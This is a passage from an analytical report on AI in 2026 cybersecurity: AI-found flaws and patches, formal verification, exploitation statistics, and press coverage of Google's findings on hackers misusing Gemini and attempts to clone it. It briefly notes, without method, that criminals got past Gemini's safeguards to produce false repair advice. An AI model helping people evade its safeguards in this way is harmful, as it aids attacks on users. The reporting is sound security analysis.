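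Twelve fixes a month is very few compared with the thousands of new flaws recorded worldwide in the same time. CodeMender can do more by changing code so that a whole type of mistake becomes harmless. It added annotations to parts of libwebp, a library that displays images, so that the finished program checks the limits of a block of memory before using it. In 2023, hackers attacked iPhones through a libwebp flaw of the type these checks guard against. Google wrote in the Munich white paper that "fixing bugs isn't enough" and that defenders must address entire classes of threats.

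### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A mathematical proof can rule out a class of flaws more completely than any number of repairs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

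Such a proof begins with a precise statement about the program, for example that it never reads memory outside its own data. The proof then derives this statement from the code in small logical steps, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms each one. A proof can cover every possible input at once, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. An input of just eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all.

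This work suits language models because their mistakes do little damage. If Claude writes a faulty step, the checker rejects it and Claude can try again, so nobody has to trust the model's judgement about the proof. Before AI, proofs were rare because they took so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In some libraries Claude had to fix bugs first, since nobody can prove that a faulty program is safe.

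The proofs guarantee only the properties in their statements. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, stolen passwords or flaws in a design that the program implements correctly. The zero-day exploit that criminals probably built with AI relied on a design flaw, which a proof of memory safety wouldn't have revealed.

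Still, this is the best evidence for the long-run forecast, because a correct proof excludes flaws that an attacker could otherwise find with a better model.

### Why a fix can help attackers first

Google Cloud's *Using AI to reverse the “defender's dilemma”* describes the older argument that attackers have the advantage, because they can choose among many targets and "need only succeed once", while defenders have to succeed at all times. Suppose a company has 500 servers and each has an independent 99.5% chance of receiving an update before an attack. The probability that all of them do is only about 8%. Intruders can still fail, because they have to avoid notice while they explore the network, but the company has lost its first defence.

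AI makes it more dangerous to delay installing a patch, because systems like exploit_agent automatically turn patches into exploits. Craig Costello told Information Age that a patch "only protects you once you've installed it". A hospital may need weeks to check that a patch doesn't disrupt its equipment.

Defenders' own discoveries can start this race. In early 2026 Hacktron AI, a research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. The Record reports that GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. The attackers stole data and installed further malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. The case shows that AI discovery protects only the customers who update in time. Hacktron did not necessarily do harm, since criminals might otherwise have found the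 flaw first and used it for longer.

Defenders who adopt AI also give attackers new software to break into. Between January 2025 and August 2026, GTIG tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related programs, over 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Markovic writes that half of the 2026 flaws affect programs for coordinating agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. New software therefore adds to the supply of flaws, which the earlier example fixed at 100.

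### What the figures for 2026 show

The best figures on attacks come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which counts 127 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The table converts these totals, as Markovic reports them, into monthly averages.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
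|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Those GTIG rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |

If the overall totals include the high-risk flaws, those flaws account for all of the increase. GTIG rates a flaw as high-risk when an attacker can use it reliably, on a wide scale and with serious effects. This would mean that attackers were getting more out of the flaws most useful to them, not just trying more of everything.

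The figures also fit GTIG's view that most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. The total rose by seven a month, with zero-days accounting for three and other flaws for four. But the counts can't show how much of the increase AI caused, because they don't include how attackers developed each exploit.

August had 22 exploited zero-days, according to Otto, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in 2026. If zero-days came independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But zero-days often come in groups. For example, the attackers who hit PaperCut's print-management software in late August combined two flaws, which could account for two of the 22. One month is also too short to establish a trend.

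Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day figures can change as investigators discover past incidents, and that they may not cover all exploitation. The count leaves out zero-days that nobody has noticed, so better detection would raise it even if attackers did nothing new.

The number of new flaws recorded in the public catalogue each month also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. By mid-November, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

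The higher total means much more work for the people who assess flaws, fix them and install the fixes. It doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous, because most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is often the first step towards repairing it.

VulnCheck found that attackers still exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws. The company's customers have to worry about the number of exploited flaws, which rises with the total even if the share is stable. At 1.4%, 50,000 recorded flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400. GTIG's share for 2026 is much lower, at 0.23%, or one flaw in 431. The two organisations presumably count different evidence as proof of exploitation, so a reader can compare each one's figures over time but shouldn't compare them with the other's.

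Flaws found by AI are somewhat more serious on average. Half of the AI-found flaws that GTIG identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. GTIG rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium-risk, twice the share among the others. But only about 3% of each group received higher ratings, the ratings where attacks grew. GTIG thinks the difference between the groups largely reflects researchers' tendency to point their agents at sensitive systems.

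Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI is the clearest sign that flaws are fixed more slowly than they are found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only 4% had a recorded fix.

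Some of the remaining reports may have been recent, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Others may be minor, or the maintainer may disagree that there is a flaw. So the figures can't show how many dangerous flaws remain unfixed. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and thousands of correct reports can overwhelm them. CodeMender's checked patches should help them more than another list of problems.

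None of these figures counts the attacks that defenders prevented. If CodeMender repairs a flaw before hackers find it, the statistics include the flaw but not the attack it might have allowed. The data can show that attackers were more active in 2026, but not how active they would have been if they had used AI and defenders had not.

### Why defenders are slower to use agents

*One does not simply defend agentically*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, whereas a defender's technical work also needs permission from the people who depend on the system.

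For this reason the NCSC argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though it still sees many uses for agents in defence. An attacker whose agent crashes nine websites and breaks into the tenth has succeeded. If a hospital's agent installs ten updates and one of them shuts down the laboratory's computers, the hospital will probably switch the agent off.

This may help to explain why, in a survey by the security company Flashpoint, only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI and many worried about the harm agents could do (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). They have some reason to worry, since Google disclosed in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, according to The Record.

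According to Mancini, Hultquist said in November that manual work would no longer be enough and that defenders would "have to embrace agentic defense" or "risk falling behind". The argument about speed is sound, because a team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late if an agent can break in within minutes of finding an opening. But the warning came in a statement that also advertised Google's own product for agentic defence. It also fits poorly with deSouza's July claim, since defenders with a decisive advantage would be unlikely to fall behind.

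Hultquist says that attackers mostly exploit known problems, a remark also quoted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). This suggests a simpler remedy, since a company can protect itself against many automated attacks without an agent, for example by installing updates sooner and disconnecting old equipment from the internet. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) similarly argue that established security controls can manage the threat from AI agents.

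So far, AI probably favours defenders who control both the code and the machines it runs on. A large cloud company can find a flaw, test the repair and install it everywhere before outsiders know about the flaw. A school with an old router depends on the manufacturer to write a patch and on an employee to install it, and attackers can now turn that patch into an exploit faster. Google's executives may be optimistic partly because their company controls its own code and machines, and the school has less reason for optimism.

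## How the press reported the findings and what the evidence can bear

Journalists drew two main stories from the February report. The first was that state-backed hackers were using Gemini at every stage of their attacks. BleepingComputer's headline was *Google says hackers are abusing Gemini AI for all attacks stages*, and several other outlets had similar ones. The second was that someone had tried to clone Gemini by sending it more than 100,000 prompts. This story spread partly through NBC News, which had interviewed John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG).

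Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) accurately reported that most of the cloning attempts seemed to come from companies and researchers, and that Google declined to name suspects. A few journalists were openly sceptical. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mocked the two companies for complaining about data theft, which is part of the dispute over who owns a model's answers. A press article reposted on longform.social noted that such large samples of Gemini's reasoning can also have legitimate uses.

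### "All stages" and the missing caveat

GTIG used "all stages" to describe the range of tasks that hackers wanted help with. UNC795, which relied on Gemini throughout its attacks, comes closest to what the headlines suggest, but its members still had to use Gemini's answers themselves. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), based on the BleepingComputer article, goes further than GTIG did. A reader could easily take "end-to-end" to mean that Gemini ran whole attacks.

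The finding that hackers used Gemini in "all stages" of an attack wasn't new. Google Threat Intelligence Group had published almost the same sentence in November 2025, and SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* had reported the same finding in February 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran are using Gemini* called Google's admission "a new paradigm shift".

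GTIG's other main finding, that no state-backed group had achieved a breakthrough, got much less attention. Fortune (2025) put a similar GTIG conclusion in its headline in January 2025. A year later, several accounts made the finding hard to find or left it out. The table includes ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* and CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at 'all stages' of attack cycle*.

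| Account of the February report | Where it mentions the lack of a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| CyberScoop | Directly under the headline |
| ITPro | Well into the article, as the lack of a "paradigm shift" |
| Tom's Hardware | Near the end, and only about malware |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Nowhere |
| The Record | Nowhere |
| Google's short announcement | Nowhere |
| Hultquist's newsletter | Nowhere |

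Google is therefore partly responsible for the omission. Hultquist's newsletter came out too late to influence the first articles, but the announcement appeared on the same day as the report, and a journalist in a hurry might have read little else. GTIG did include the finding in the report's opening summary, where anyone who opened the report could have found it quickly.

### How copying by companies became state hacking

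The most serious mistakes came from mixing up the cloning attempts with the state hacking. Shein (2026), in *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*, wrote that Google had tied the cloning attempts to actors in countries including North Korea, Russia and China. GTIG didn't connect the attempts to any country. It named those three countries when discussing hacking and propaganda, so Shein probably combined two separate passages.

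Infosecurity Magazine first attributed the cloning attempts to financially motivated criminals, then repeated Google's statement that they came from researchers and companies. ITPro first attributed them to state-backed groups and later said that such groups were not responsible. A careful reader can notice these contradictions, but Shein's article contained no similar contradiction to alert its readers.

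Google's wording makes this confusion more likely. GTIG uses "attack" and "adversary" for both copying a model and breaking into a network. Google's announcement calls the copying "a type of corporate espionage" and blames only private companies, leaving out the researchers. A doctoral student who collects Gemini's answers for an experiment may be breaking Google's terms, but few people would call that espionage.

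Other errors were smaller:

- Tom's Hardware listed India in its subheading among the countries whose hackers used Gemini. GTIG doesn't mention India.
- The same article claimed that propagandists made images to "rile up Western audiences". GTIG doesn't say whom the propaganda was for.
- CyberScoop described UNC795, a Chinese group, as North Korean. It also added North Korea to the countries that used Gemini for propaganda.
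- ITPro called UNC6418 "UNC6148". The number is the only name this group has, so a reader who searches for the wrong one won't find it.

SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) used HONESTCUE as its example, although GTIG reported no victims of that malware. The phrase "live cyberattacks" would have described PROMPTSTEAL more accurately.

### What Google can observe

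PCWorld's *State-sponsored hackers love Gemini, Google says* (2026) said Gemini was apparently the "model of choice" for state-sponsored attacks. Google's evidence can't support this. If a group sent 100 requests to Gemini and 900 to other companies' models, Google's records would show only the 100 sent to Gemini. Some attacks have used other models, such as Claude in the espionage case Anthropic reported and Qwen in PROMPTSTEAL.

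Google Threat Intelligence Group has evidence from outside Gemini, including Mandiant's investigations. It says the September and November editions both cover "Gemini and other non-Google tools".

GTIG can usually detect hackers' use of another company's model only if they leave a trace. PROMPTSTEAL's code contained the name of the model it used, and the operator of exploit_agent left a server open to the internet. Someone who has ChatGPT translate a phishing email leaves only a well-written email. When hackers use other companies' services, GTIG therefore probably learns more about their use of AI in malware than in research and writing, even though research and writing may be far more common.

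Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, and hackers who choose them don't end up with a much weaker model. CyberScoop cites a December 2025 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that open models catch up with the best commercial ones within four to eight months.

### Why more detected misuse may not mean more misuse

SC Media took the "more than 40" groups in its headline from GTIG's count for its January 2025 report. Without a comparable count for late 2025, nobody outside Google can tell whether more state-backed groups were using Gemini by then.

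Even a higher count would be hard to interpret. The number of hackers Google detects depends on three things:

Detected hackers = users × share who are hackers × share of hackers detected

Suppose that Gemini has a million users, one in 10,000 is a hacker, and Google detects 20% of the hackers, or 20 people. A year later, Gemini has two million users, the share of hackers is the same, and Google detects 30% of them, or 60 people. The number of detected hackers has tripled, although the actual number has only doubled and a given user is no more likely to be a hacker. These numbers are invented, but the number of users, the share who are hackers, and the detection rate can each change from one report to the next.

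Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says in the report that distillation attacks are "on the rise". It also says that Google keeps developing techniques to detect them, so Google should find more even if the true number stays the same. The number probably did grow, since OpenAI and Anthropic complained about distillation too, but GTIG's report can't show by how much.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) also gives no error rates. The LLM that helped analyse prompts for its January 2025 report could have overlooked suspicious prompts or misread innocent ones, and GTIG hasn't published a test of how often this happens. GTIG expresses its confidence in attributions in words, such as "likely" for APT41, so readers can't calculate how many to expect to be wrong. If each of the six groups that GTIG linked to a country had an independent 90% chance of being correctly identified, the chance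 that all six were correct would be about 53%, though one mistake would not affect most of the report.

The missing totals matter more for some decisions than others. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google's researchers warned in September 2026 that so many groups had adopted AI that defenders should expect it to play a part in future attacks. A company can follow that advice whether 60% or 95% of hackers use AI, but a government that wants to know whether a new rule for AI companies has reduced misuse needs figures on misuse from before and after the rule.

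### Google's interest in the findings

Google sells both Gemini and protection against hackers. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SiliconANGLE that the report looked like "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI as investors were losing interest. He agreed that AI can speed up simple tasks, even for state-backed groups, but objected to "sensationalized conclusions" about its power in hacking.

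The second objection fits some of the headlines better than the report, since GTIG denied that there had been a breakthrough. But Jamie Collier, a senior GTIG adviser, also used dramatic language in a LinkedIn post quoted by ITPro, calling the report a "turning point" and writing of "industrial-scale extraction" of models. The only campaign whose size GTIG gave had more than 100,000 prompts, and collecting 100,000 long answers might cost only about $5,000.

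Kolochenko also warned that Google could be liable for damage by hackers it knew were using its service, and thought that cheap customer checks could have prevented the misuse. Such checks would stop some people, but would be less effective against a state that gives its workers false identities or a thief using an honest customer's API key. And if finding hackers among its users makes a company easier to sue, the company has a reason to stop looking for them, or at least to stop publishing what it finds.

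That would be a loss, because only Google has records of what people ask Gemini. Nobody else could have reported that UNC2970 was researching salaries at defence companies. Hultquist says GTIG publishes the reports to improve "our collective understanding" of misuse. An incomplete account from an interested party serves that purpose better than no account, as long as readers consider which claims help the company.

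GTIG's admissions are easier to believe than its claims of success, because it gained little by disclosing that UNC795 had used Gemini several days a week or that criminals had got past Gemini's safeguards to create false repair advice. The claims that Google protected Gemini's reasoning traces in real time and made the model better at refusing such requests help Google's business, and GTIG published no measurements to support them. The finding of no breakthrough is harder to judge by Google's interests, because it reassures people who worry about Gemini but also weakens the case for buying new security products.

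### What outsiders can check

GTIG shared some of its evidence, in the form of technical traces, with registered users. How much an outsider can check depends mostly on whether the activity left traces outside Google's systems.

| Finding | Evidence outside Google | What only Google can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE | Malware samples and the requests they send | How often copies of it contacted Gemini |
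| COINBAIT | The kit's code, with its Lovable component and wordy messages | Little, since the makers used another company's AI service |
| False repair advice | Shared conversations and infected computers | How many people opened the Gemini conversations |
| State-backed groups' use of Gemini | Phishing messages or malware, if a group sent any | Who owned the accounts, what they asked and what Gemini answered |
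| Attempts to copy Gemini | Possibly a model trained on the answers | The prompts, the accounts and how much reasoning got out |

The finding about false repair advice has the best independent support. Huntress reconstructed an infection that began with a ChatGPT conversation, and Kaspersky found a similar campaign, so the finding does not depend on Google's records. The Record reports that HONESTCUE is consistent with earlier research by the security company Cato Networks, which found criminals experimenting with malware that uses LLMs. That research supports GTIG's view that such malware exists, but not its claims about HONESTCUE's author.

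Other companies can confirm the general pattern of state-backed groups' AI use, but not what a particular group asked Gemini. According to SC Media, GTIG's January 2025 findings were consistent with a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had published the year before. Those two companies also sell AI, but Mandiant cites a similar claim from the security company Kaspersky, that Bluenoroff, a group that overlaps with North Korea's UNC1069, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to alter images. Google could let independent reviewers read a sample of the groups' prompts in confidence, which would reveal much less to hackers than publishing them.

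The accusations of copying have weaker support than their number suggests, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on their own records and would all benefit from stricter rules against it. Their agreement makes it likely that distillation is common, but it doesn't show whether GTIG correctly judged the purpose of the 100,000 prompts.

Outsiders may also find it harder to check who is behind an attack. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware. Bitdefender described seven families of remote access tools, programs that let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. Uren expects AI to make it much harder to group attacks by who carried them out. Analysts often do this by looking for reused code, but hackers who can quickly generate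 a new tool with AI have less reason to reuse an old one. Analysts would then have to rely more on other clues, such as who owns the account that requested the code, which only the AI company can see.
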